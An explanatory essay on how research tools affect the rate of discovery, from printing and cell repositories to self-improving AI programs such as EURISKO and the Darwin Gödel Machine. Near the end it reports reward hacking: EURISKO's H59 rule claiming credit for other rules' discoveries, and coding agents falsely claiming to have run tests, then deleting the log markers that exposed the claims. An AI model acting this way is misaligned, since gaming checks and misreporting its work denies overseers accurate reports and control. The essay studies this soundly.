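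Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. Economists had found no effect of printing on the productivity or income of whole countries. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, compared cities instead. The 205 cities that had presses by 1500 grew about 21% more over the next century than cities without presses, after he adjusted for ports, universities, political capitals and other influences. They had not grown significantly faster in the century before.

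Printers might still have picked cities that were about to grow, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz to predict which cities adopted the press. Casting good type took a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony that was a trade secret, and most early printers had learned the craft from Gutenberg's circle. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press, whatever their prospects. Using only the differences in adoption predicted by that distance, Dittmar estimated the extra growth at 78%. He found no significant effect when he used distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg instead, which supports his method. But the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1% to more than 200%.

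The main weakness is that Dittmar measured population rather than invention. Many early books taught merchants arithmetic and bookkeeping, and the benefit was concentrated in ports. Inland cities with early presses grew little faster than those without. Dittmar thinks printing probably did less for industrial techniques, which spread mainly when skilled workers moved. So his results may reflect trade more than invention. Cities also grew mostly by attracting migrants, so some of their gain may have been a loss for other places.

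*Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2010) came closer to measuring research itself. Biologists often need the cells that other biologists have used, but these are easily mixed up or contaminated. In the 1970s one vigorous cell line, HeLa, turned out to have contaminated dozens of others, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research. Biological resource centers store cells and microbes, check their identity and send them to anyone who needs them. One center kept a microbe from a Yellowstone hot spring even though nobody had a practical use for it. More than 15 years after the microbe was discovered, Kary Mullis used it to develop the polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA.

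Important materials are more likely to end up in such a center, so a simple comparison would exaggerate its effect. Furman and Stern found three collections that had moved to the American Type Culture Collection for unrelated reasons. Two of the host institutions had funding problems, and the scientist who ran the third collection changed jobs. The researchers tracked citations to 108 articles about these materials and to 108 similar articles, mostly from the same journals and years.

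After the move, citations to the first group rose by 57% to 135%, depending on the statistical method. The increase was about 40% at first and more than 125% after ten years. Articles in the first group would have had about twice as many citations as the others even without the move, so it was important to adjust for that difference.

Citations show that scientists used the earlier work, but not how much they discovered with it. A biologist who orders one cell line might have done equally good work with another. Furman and Stern checked for this using closely related articles by the same authors. Citations to those articles also rose, which makes it less likely that scientists merely switched from one material to another. But the study covers a single center and doesn't show whether biology as a whole moved faster.

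### More researchers for the same growth

A tool can help everyone who uses it while the field gets harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research productivity, the rate of progress in a field divided by the research effort put in. They estimated effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

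| What improved | Change in research productivity per year |
|---|---|
| Number of transistors on a chip, 1971–2014 | −6.8% |
| Crop yields from better seeds | About −5% |
| Survival from cancer and heart disease | About −5% |
| Individual American firms | About −10% on average |
| The US economy since the 1930s | −5.1% |

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout this period, as Moore's law originally described, but the research effort behind each doubling grew 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues get an 8-fold increase when they count research spending more narrowly and a 26-fold increase when they count it more broadly, so the exact size is uncertain, but effort rose under every count. They also studied corn, using yield data that begin in the 1960s, when Corn Belt farmers already planted almost nothing but hybrids. Having hybridization as a method of inventing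 therefore did not stop corn breeding from getting harder.

Whether ideas are getting "harder to find" depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues count equal percentage gains as equal, but concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why equal percentage gains should be the benchmark. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, so 18 times as many researchers were adding about three million times as many transistors each year. Measured by transistors added, each researcher became roughly 165,000 times more productive.

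Neither measure is wrong. Percentages are more useful for this dispute, because the question is whether growth speeds up or slows down.

### How tools improve while research productivity falls

The figures for chips already include the benefit of better tools. Chip designers had faster computers and better simulations every year, and they still needed 18 times the effort. If these tools made each researcher 10% more effective every year, the remaining problems must have become about 18% harder each year for research productivity to fall by 6.8%.

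Bloom and colleagues count spending on laboratory equipment as research effort, so a machine that does the work of ten researchers brings no measured gain if it costs as much as ten researchers.

Problems can become harder because each new solution has to beat all the earlier ones. Evenson and Kislev (2005) model plant breeding as a search and apply the model to the Green Revolution, which spread high-yielding crops to poorer countries. In the simplest kind of search, a breeder tests varieties at random and keeps the best one so far. Each of the first n varieties is equally likely to be the best of them, so the chance that the nth one sets a new record is 1/n. After 1,000 tests, only about one variety in a thousand is an improvement.

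The table gives the number of new records a breeder can expect if she tests 100 varieties a year for ten years and then gets a machine that lets her test 1,000 a year.

| Period | Without the machine | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Years 11–19 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Years 20–28 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Years 29–37 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The machine gives her a permanent lead that approaches 2.3 records, but she soon finds new records at almost the same rate as she would have without it. To keep finding them at a steady rate, her testing speed has to grow exponentially.

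Real breeders do better than this because they cross their best plants instead of starting over. A method like hybridization can also open up a much better set of varieties to search, but breeders use up the easy finds in that set too.

Falling research productivity, often cited as evidence against an intelligence explosion, is weaker evidence than it seems. In the growth models, progress accelerates if r, the technology's growth rate divided by that of research effort, is above 1. The number of transistors grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 6.8%, so r was about 5. If more transistors had supplied proportionally more chip researchers, progress would have accelerated even though research productivity was falling. But transistors did not supply researchers, so Intel had to hire people to increase its research effort.

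An r of 5 is probably too high, because chipmakers also benefited from discoveries in other fields, which the measure of research effort leaves out. For the whole economy, r is much lower. Research effort has grown by 4.3% a year, so r would be less than a half even if productivity had grown by 2% a year. Whether research could sustain an explosion therefore depends on the field, and on whether its products can do the research.

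### AI as a method of inventing

In 2018 the economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern suggested that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, could be a method of inventing that is useful in many fields. Unlike hybridization, which helped plant breeders, a program that finds patterns in data could help chemists, astronomers and engineers.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known example. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years, and AlphaFold often predicts it well in far less time. But a biologist still has to find out what the protein does in a living cell, and a new drug still needs clinical trials. Amdahl's law applies here as it does to chip design, so the speedup of the whole project depends on what share of its time went into finding the shape.

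The broadest measurement covers tens of millions of scientific papers. Qianyue Hao and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that scientists who use AI publish more papers and receive more citations than those who do not, but that research using AI covers a narrower range of topics. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, which could partly explain the first result. Furman and Stern worked to avoid this problem. The second result suggests that AI may draw scientists toward questions with plenty of data. Most of the papers date from before AI systems could carry out long research projects largely by themselves, so they provide evidence about AI as a tool for human researchers but little about what happens when AI does most of the research.

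### A higher level or lasting faster growth

A tool can raise the level of progress once, like the breeder's machine, or make progress permanently faster. Dittmar's estimates of the extra growth of early printing cities over one, two and three centuries allow a rough test for printing. The last column shows what the extra growth would have been if the first century's advantage had continued at the same rate.

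| Period | Estimated extra growth | With a lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1600 | 21% | 21% |
| 1500–1700 | 30% | 46% |
| 1500–1800 | 35% | 77% |

Most of the advantage came in the first century, which looks much more like a one-time gain. Ports are a possible exception, since those with early presses kept a large lead in all three centuries, but Dittmar had complete data for only 16 of them. Printers also reached many more cities during the 1500s, so if printing permanently sped up growth everywhere, a comparison between cities would not show it.

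Corn is a better candidate for a lasting change. American corn yields had hardly risen for decades before hybrids arrived, and they have kept rising since. But fertilizer, machinery and a growing amount of research also contributed. If research productivity falls by 5% a year, breeders must double their effort about every 14 years to keep yields growing at the same rate.

Bloom and colleagues describe growth in US income per person since 1870 as relatively stable or even declining. That period includes hybrid corn, electronic computers, the polymerase chain reaction, and a 23-fold rise in research effort since the 1930s. None of these visibly raised the economy's growth rate permanently. But growth might well have slowed without them, so they may have mattered a great deal by keeping it steady.

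Most likely, each such invention raised the level of progress once, and a long series of them, along with a growing number of researchers, kept growth going. The search model predicts this for tools that do not improve themselves. Printing technology barely changed between 1500 and 1800, and better corn did not improve the methods for breeding corn. A research tool that kept getting faster would be different. In the breeder's search, if testing speed grows by a fixed percentage each year, new records arrive at a steady rate, and that rate rises only if the percentage also rises.

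## What writing, notation and computers do to human thinking

A farmer who plants hybrid corn thinks much as she did when she saved her own seed. Writing, numerals and computers are harder to classify. They are outside the brain, but using them for years may change how people think, so they could be improvements to the tools, to the mind or to both.

### Engelbart's plan

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, treated a person and her tools as a single system. The system included the person, the language she thinks in, her artifacts (physical objects such as pencils and computers), her methods, and the training that lets her use them all. He wanted to make the system as a whole more intelligent, without trying to raise anyone's "native human intelligence".

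Engelbart expected a change in one part to spread to the others. He imagined a typewriter with a stylus that copied any line of text it passed over. A writer could write down her thoughts in any order and assemble each draft from pieces of the last. Because revising was easy, she could follow more complicated trains of thought and keep files that had been too much trouble before. Those files would make still more elaborate methods practical.

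Engelbart also wanted to use each gain to get the next one. He recommended pursuing the quickest gains first and starting with computer programmers, because it is easy to check whether a program works and because the researchers would have to write many programs themselves, so they would be making better tools for their own work. He called this the plan's "regenerative feature". In a 1999 talk, *Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ and Aerospace Industry*, he described it as a way to "improve the way we improve". The Doug Engelbart Institute uses A for a company's ordinary work, B for improving that work, and C for improving the way the company improves. Activity C is Good's type II learning, carried out by an organization.

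### The hidden work in writing

Hanson thought Engelbart had come closer than anyone he knew to building a set of tools that improved one another in a rapid burst. In 1968 Engelbart showed about 1,000 computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart's team had the right idea early and the skill to build it, yet it never got far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson asked what chance anyone should have given the team of getting that far ahead.

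Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart could save a writer from retyping a page but could not change the hidden process by which her brain comes up with a good sentence. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work of writing consists of struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would really be 2%, essentially by Amdahl's law.

Yudkowsky supposed the factor of ten rather than measuring it. He also treated the typewriter as a source of delay, whereas Engelbart mainly claimed that easier revision would let people handle more complicated ideas. Their deeper disagreement was about what holds people back. Engelbart wrote that a person's effectiveness had "little likelihood of being intelligence limited". Yudkowsky thought the hidden workings of the brain were the limit, and that no software could turn an average user into another Engelbart.

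Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that he cared only about gains that people could reinvest in better tools, and that ordinary office work did not count. He said that some programmers still strongly preferred Emacs, an old text editor that people can use without a mouse, and he doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

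The mouse is a convenient example for Yudkowsky. Programmers without compilers, or chip designers without simulations, would lose far more than 10%. Hanson was surely right about that, but a large gain does not guarantee a runaway loop. Yudkowsky had a better explanation of why Engelbart's team stayed level with everyone else, which is that a small team gets nearly all its technology from outside. If it creates 1% of the progress it uses, making its own work 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%.

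The Doug Engelbart Institute offers a different explanation in *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*. It says that research and markets took another path and fell far short of what Engelbart had shown to be possible. On this view, the world adopted his artifacts but not the methods and training he designed to go with them.

### Multiplying in two notations

Notation supports Engelbart's argument better than the typewriter does, because it changes the steps of a thought and not just the speed of recording it. In his example, someone herding 27 sheep who can count has to remember only one number, instead of what every sheep looks like.

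The computer scientist Kenneth Iverson devoted his 1979 Turing Award lecture, "Notation as a Tool of Thought", to how notation helps people think. He quoted the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote that good notation frees the brain from unnecessary work and "in effect increases the mental power of the race".

The table shows how this works for 23 × 14. It uses the long Roman form of 14, XIIII, because the subtractive form, XIV, would complicate the Roman method further.

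| Step | XXIII × XIIII | 23 × 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | Each of five symbols by each of five symbols, for 25 products | 4 × 3, 4 × 2, 1 × 3 and 1 × 2, for four products |
| Collect | Two Cs, eleven Xs and twelve Is | 92 and 230 |
| Combine | Exchange ten Is for an X, then ten Xs for a C | Add the columns |
| Answer | CCCXXII | 322 |

The difference grows with the numbers. For 388 × 277, the Roman method takes 88 products and the Hindu-Arabic method takes nine. In practice, Romans did such calculations on counting boards and used numerals mainly to write down the results.

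In 1995 the cognitive scientists Jiajie Zhang and Donald Norman compared number systems by what a person can see on the page and what she must remember. In Hindu-Arabic numerals, a digit's position shows whether it counts ones, tens or hundreds, so lining up the columns gives each product its correct place value. But the shape of a 7 doesn't show its value, and the method works only for someone who has memorized the multiplication table. For the Roman calculation above, she needs to know only that X times X is C, X times I is X, and I times I is I. The better notation therefore requires more training, which is why Engelbart counted training as part of the system.

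Iverson also wanted notation to suggest new ideas. In his own, +/ before a list of numbers means their sum and ×/ means their product. Anyone who has learned these can guess how to write the largest number in the list, because the same pattern works with the symbol for "the larger of". He had developed this notation to describe calculations in his teaching, and it became the programming language APL, which people then used to write other programs.

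### Taking the tool away

The removal test is a rough way to tell whether a tool has changed its user's mind. Someone who has used the tool for a while does a task without it, alongside people who never had it. If she does about as well as they do, the tool left her mind unchanged. If she does better, the tool retrained her mind, and if she does worse, the tool weakened it. Philosophers who hold that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind would object that the test removes part of the person.

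Engelbart tested writing with a pencil tied to a brick. Writing became slower and less precise, and anyone who hurried had to write larger. He guessed that if people had never had a better pencil, the effort of writing would have discouraged long calculations and careful written arguments. But he measured only handwriting, so his experiment shows how much writers depend on a light pencil, not how years of using one had affected their minds.

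A better example is the mental abacus. Children learn to calculate on a real abacus, then use the same method on an imagined one. In 2012 Michael Frank and David Barner studied skilled children in India and found that they stored the imagined abacus in visual memory, column by column. A distracting verbal task disrupted them much less than people without the training, which suggests that the children were calculating in pictures while the others were using words.

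But the gain was narrow. Visual memory holds only a few items at once, so the children could keep track of about three or four columns. Barner, Frank and colleagues later ran a three-year trial in which they randomly chose which schoolchildren would learn the method. Those children learned a new way to use their existing memory and became better at arithmetic, but their working memory and other basic abilities did not improve.

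One might expect writing to have a broader effect, but this is hard to test because most people learn to read at school, where they also learn many other things. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole described an exception, the Vai people of Liberia. The Vai have their own script, which they taught one another at home and used for letters and records. Some Vai also attended schools that taught in English, and others learned to read the Quran in Arabic.

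Scribner and Cole gave Vai people tasks in sorting, logic and memory. Literacy in the Vai script made little difference to general reasoning, while schooling made people better at explaining their answers. Vai readers were better at some skills similar to what they used the script for, such as explaining a game to somebody who had never seen it. People who had memorized the Quran were better at remembering words in order. So literacy seems to train particular skills, and school probably deserves some of the credit that writing gets for abstract thought.

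Brain scans show that even this limited retraining physically changes the brain. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues reported scanning 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 as children. In readers, part of the left visual cortex responded more strongly to written words, and somewhat less to faces, than it did in people who could not read. Readers' brains also responded more strongly to spoken sentences. People who had learned to read as adults showed most of the same changes as those who had learned as children.

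Learning to read rewires part of the brain through the eyes, which complicates Yudkowsky's claim that the brain has stayed the same since the first farmers. He also wrote, in the Engelbart debate, that turning an average user into a great inventor would very probably require rewiring the brain directly, since nothing a person sees or does could accomplish it. Learning to read doesn't refute that claim, because it reuses circuits that were already there and nobody has shown that it makes readers much more inventive.

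### Students who lose their chatbot

A chatbot can explain a problem or solve it for the user, so the removal test could show either a gain or a loss in the user's own skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with nearly a thousand high school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in about fifty classrooms in Turkey in the fall of 2023 and included four 90-minute math sessions. One group practiced with textbooks and notes. A second also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers.

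Students using GPT Base earned practice grades 48% higher than the textbook group's, but their grades on an exam without AI were 17% lower. GPT Tutor raised practice grades by 127%, and its users then did about as well on the exam as the textbook group. The safeguards therefore prevented most of the harm, but almost none of the improvement in practice carried over to the exam.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports similar losses in three experiments with 1,222 adults. About half the participants could use GPT-5 while they practiced fractions or reading questions for several minutes. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

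| Experiment | Solved, after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The result in the top row is too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with AI could pass by copying answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak students in the AI group. When the researchers used a pretest to decide whom to exclude, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

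In that improved experiment, people who had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, against 76% for those who had asked for hints. The two groups had started out about equally skilled, but they chose how to use the AI, so some other difference may explain the gap. People may also have done worse because they were less motivated. They earned the same pay whether or not they got the answers right, and a hard fraction problem may feel less worth doing just after a machine has been solving such problems instantly. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

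An experiment at Middlebury College had the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, though a gap of that size could be chance (p = 0.068). Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating, which was more common in the AI group, but nobody cheated on the later test.

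The students who had AI write for them showed no lasting improvement. Their first essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary), but their unaided essays a week later were slightly worse. This result fits the other experiments, but it comes from only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people.

Much of the disagreement between these results comes from differences in the tasks. In Turkey, the chatbot could do exactly what the exam would later require, so students who used it for answers missed the practice. At Middlebury, it could write the essay, but the test covered facts about the subject. Study time there was also fixed, and students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. A chatbot can do more harm when students are free to finish early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*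 (2026) supports this with data from millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, linking ordinary use of generative AI to less time on mathematics problems and less knowledge afterwards. Students were not randomly assigned to use AI, however, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a trial.

Across 14 other trials that tested students without AI, Contractor and Reyes calculated an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The results varied widely. In four of six experiments that steered some students toward explanations or hints, those students did better on later tests than students who used the same AI without that guidance. Experience may also matter, since in one trial a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

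*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that AI raised other students' homework scores in a course on mathematical proof but made no significant difference to their scores on the next exam. Nobody knows which result is most common outside experiments. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that trials can measure learning only on a small scale, while AI companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people but do not show what those people have learned.

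People also misjudge how much such a tool will help them. Middlebury students who had not been allowed to use AI guessed it would have raised their scores a week later by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect. Yudkowsky suspected Engelbart of a similar mistake about the typewriter.

### Unchanged, retrained or weakened

The same tool can belong in more than one category, depending on how people use it.

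| Tool | With the tool | After removal | Effect on the mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier text editing | Faster revision | No good test | Probably little change |
| Hindu-Arabic numerals | Far fewer steps | Short sums still work in the head; long ones do not | Retrained, within limits |
| Abacus | Fast arithmetic | Skilled users picture three or four columns | Retrained for arithmetic |
| Writing | Records and letters | Stronger brain responses to speech; a few better skills | Retrained in particular skills |
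| GPT Tutor | Practice grades up 127% | About the same as the textbook group | Unchanged |
| GPT Base | Practice grades up 48% | Exam grades down 17% | Weakened, or missed practice |
| ChatGPT for a new subject | Better essays | Probably a small gain after a week | Taught, if students did their own writing |

A tool that leaves the mind unchanged, and so fails the removal test, can still speed up research for as long as people have it. Scientists rarely have to work without their computers. But only retraining changes the optimizer, and Yudkowsky's sharp division between a fixed brain and improving tools leaves out this change. Learning better notation partly changed how people thought, and they then used it to do better mathematics and invent further notation.

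That loop is slow because nobody inherits the retraining. Readers' children are born unable to read, and each needs years of practice to reach the point where the parents started. A skilled abacus user also cannot add ten columns to her visual memory, however good her method becomes. An AI's developers, by contrast, can copy a trained network in full.

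## Experiments with programs that modify themselves

Unlike a reader or an abacus user, a program can edit its own workings and run the new version within minutes. Researchers have let programs do this since the late 1970s, and many of those programs got better at their tasks. To find out whether they also got better at making improvements, an experimenter has to give both the old and new versions the same new thing to improve and compare the results.

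### EURISKO

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat presented AM, a program that searched for mathematical concepts by altering short pieces of code. It started with sets and reached arithmetic, but Haase (1987) observes in *Discovery Systems* that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. AM could not find new heuristics (rules of thumb about what to try next) for the new areas it reached.

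Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could use heuristics to rewrite other heuristics because he stored them in the same format as everything else the program worked on (Lenat, 1983, *EURISKO*). This took him years. At first each heuristic was a long piece of code, and almost any edit broke it. He split the code into small labeled parts, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3, and after that many edits produced something sensible.

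In one run, EURISKO loosened a heuristic by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new conditions marked the heuristic as relevant much more often, but it was useful no more often than before. EURISKO deleted the new version and slightly improved its way of improving itself by writing several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against ever making that change to a heuristic's conditions.

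EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players design fleets on a fixed budget under more than a hundred pages of rules. The program simulated battles between its own designs and turned the lessons into new heuristics. Most human players brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, it lost 15 ships in the first exchange and the enemy lost 5, but after four exchanges it had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. It won the national tournament in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules.

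Many of EURISKO's ideas were loopholes. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat didn't mind, since he wanted to win the tournament rather than learn about naval warfare.

EURISKO also found loopholes in itself. One new heuristic, H59, quickly reached almost the highest possible score. Lenat eventually found that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. He had designed EURISKO to have almost no protected level, but because the heuristics could edit any safeguard he wrote, he had to add a small "meta-level" of code that they could not change. EURISKO could also edit the code that controlled its search, but Lenat reports that this always caused bugs.

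EURISKO also needed Lenat, who let it run overnight and then spent the morning removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. At first every concept listed him as its creator, but according to the journalist George Johnson, more and more came to list a heuristic instead. Lenat still gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win. EURISKO probably got somewhat better at improving, since general heuristics from 1981 helped it design the 1982 fleet quickly. But nobody can say how much of this it would have managed without a person choosing which heuristics to keep.

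It did less well in mathematics. After about 500 hours it had considered a thousand new concepts. Eleven of them were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful heuristic for set theory or number theory. Eventually its improvements stopped leading to further improvements, and Lenat could not get it going again.

Yudkowsky's explanation was that EURISKO lacked insight. It made edits blindly or by simple rules, so it couldn't find the rare good changes quickly. Lenat concluded that the program knew too little, though he had expected to run short of computing time or of good ways to represent knowledge. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum compare the program to a campfire too small and too far from the trees to start a major blaze. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), Lenat adds that even the largest learning programs knew only a tiny fraction of what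 a six-year-old knows, and that people learn mostly at the edge of what they already know.

These explanations overlap, because seeing which changes are promising depends largely on knowledge. Lenat's remedy was Cyc, a project to enter millions of everyday facts by hand. He expected it to start learning mostly on its own around 1994, but it did not. That is evidence against entering facts by hand as a remedy, but not against his diagnosis. Language models later acquired a huge range of everyday knowledge from text, so researchers could try self-modification again without EURISKO's main handicap.

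### The Gödel machine

Lenat had to supervise EURISKO because nothing guaranteed that its edits were improvements. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine with such a guarantee, the Gödel machine. It contains an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its own code, its surroundings and the score it should maximize. The machine rewrites itself only after proving that making a change now will bring a higher expected score than continuing to search for a better one. It can rewrite any of its code this way, including the proof searcher.

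Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperagents* that such machines remain impractical. The main difficulty is writing the axioms that a proof would need. A programmer can define sorting exactly and prove that a new method sorts a list correctly in fewer steps. But nobody can write down axioms that would prove a new prompt will help a program fix bugs it has not yet seen. Most useful edits are only likely to help, and the evidence for them comes from trying them.

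Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described another difficulty in 2013. Before the machine can approve a successor that will act on whatever it can prove, the machine must establish that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system cannot establish this in general for its own logic. It may be able to do so for a weaker logic, but then each successor would have to use a weaker logic than its predecessor.

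Finding the proofs is easier than it was in 2003, because AI systems now prove hard theorems and computers can check the results. But that doesn't help when the axioms are missing, so the researchers who built working systems replaced proofs with tests.

### Language models that edit their own software

In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues described the Self-Taught Optimizer. It began with a short program, the improver, which took another program, asked a language model for better versions and returned the one that scored highest. The researchers then ran the improver on itself, scoring each new version by how well it improved other programs. With GPT-4, the improver got better, including on tasks it had not seen. The model rediscovered known search methods, such as keeping several promising candidates instead of one. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the improver got worse on average, so whether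 the process helps depends on how good the language model is. Zelikman and colleagues did not consider this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) applies the idea to a complete coding agent. The agent examines its past failures, edits its own code, and then attempts a set of programming problems. Every version that still works goes into an archive, and later rounds can start from any archived version, even one that scored poorly. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, which contains real faults in open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%. Its score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

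The researchers then removed one component at a time. When the original agent made all the edits, instead of the improved agents, scores rose early on and then leveled off below those of the full system. When each round had to build on the latest version instead of the archive, the agents made little progress because one bad edit harmed every later version. So some of the gain, though not all of it, apparently depended on recursion.

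This leaves some doubt about whether the agents became better at improving themselves. The experiment assumes that an agent that is better at fixing other people's code is also better at fixing its own. Wenyi Wang and colleagues tested this assumption later in 2025 and found that an agent's score was a poor predictor of how well its descendants would do.

H59 also had a successor. The agents sometimes claimed to have run tests that they had not run. The researchers set the system to reduce these false claims, which they detected by looking for certain markers in the agents' logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, lists keeping such open-ended processes from degenerating as a separate challenge.

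### A model that trains itself

Those systems changed only the software around a model. In 2025 Adam Zweiger and colleagues described SEAL, in which a language model changes its own weights. The model reads a passage and writes study notes about it, such as facts that the passage implies. A training program adjusts the weights using the notes, and the model then answers questions without seeing the passage. If it answers well, it receives a reward for the notes.

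After training on the passage alone, the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly. Adding its own notes to the training data raised this to 39.7%, and two rounds of training that rewarded better notes raised it to 47.0%. Notes from GPT-4.1, a far more capable model, gave 46.3%.

SEAL improved in two ways that are easy to confuse. Learning a passage changed the model's weights but only made it better at answering questions about that passage. The model also learned to write better notes, which made it better at learning from any passage and so improved its ability to improve. The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% measures this second kind of improvement. However, the model could not change the training algorithm or the reward rule, and it forgot earlier passages as it studied more.

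### Editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine had a fixed step that analyzed each agent's failures and selected what the agent should work on next. Zhang and colleagues see this step as a bottleneck. It did little harm in programming, because a better coder is usually also better at editing its own code, but an agent that learned to write better poems would not get better at reprogramming itself.

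Their hyperagents put both jobs in one program, in which one part does the task and another edits the program, including itself. The starting version was deliberately simple, and its task part made a single call to a language model. Zhang and colleagues tried hyperagents on programming, predicting which research papers reviewers would accept, designing rewards for training robots, and grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. In programming, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. On paper review and robot rewards, they did much better than the Darwin Gödel Machine, unless people customized it for those tasks.

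The most useful experiment separated skill at improving agents from skill at doing tasks. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them build agents for grading mathematics, which they had never done. The hyperagents were still effective. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part that edits rather than the part that does the task, so the hyperagents had learned something general about how to improve agents. For example, they had added a memory that lasted from one round to the next and a record of which changes had worked.

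This is the best evidence so far that a program can redesign its own method of improvement and benefit from doing so. But Zhang and colleagues do not claim that progress sped up. The language model and the tests did not change, and in the main experiments neither did the rule for choosing which versions to build on.

| Program | What it could change | What stayed protected | Did it get better at improving? |
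|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its heuristics and their format | Safeguards on its scoring | Somewhat, with Lenat's help |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The code that improves other code | Model and tests | Yes with GPT-4, no with GPT-3.5 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code and tools | Model, tests and the choice of what to fix | Probably, in programming |
| SEAL | Its weights | Training algorithm and rewards | Yes, at writing its own training material |
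| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the editing procedure | Model, tests and the choice of parents | Yes, including in a new field |

EURISKO is the only one of the five programs that its maker clearly ran until it stalled. The other runs ended when the researchers stopped them. One SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, and SEAL was trained with rewards for only two rounds. These runs are too short to show whether k is above or below 1.

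The tests stayed protected in all of the later systems. Baum's argument about the auctioneer suggests that this protection need not slow a system down. Researchers keep it because a program that can edit its own scoring can often raise its score more easily than it can improve, as H59 and the missing markers show.

### AlphaEvolve and the systems beneath it

An AI can also improve the computing systems it runs on. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a program and an automatic test to select the best versions. Google used it on its own computing systems, including those that train Gemini. AlphaEvolve doesn't edit itself, but it can benefit from some of these improvements by using a later Gemini model.

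| What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported result |
|---|---|
| The rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers | Recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average |
| A matrix multiplication routine used in Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| A routine for the attention mechanism | Up to 32.5% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips | Fewer unnecessary bits, in a design for a coming chip |

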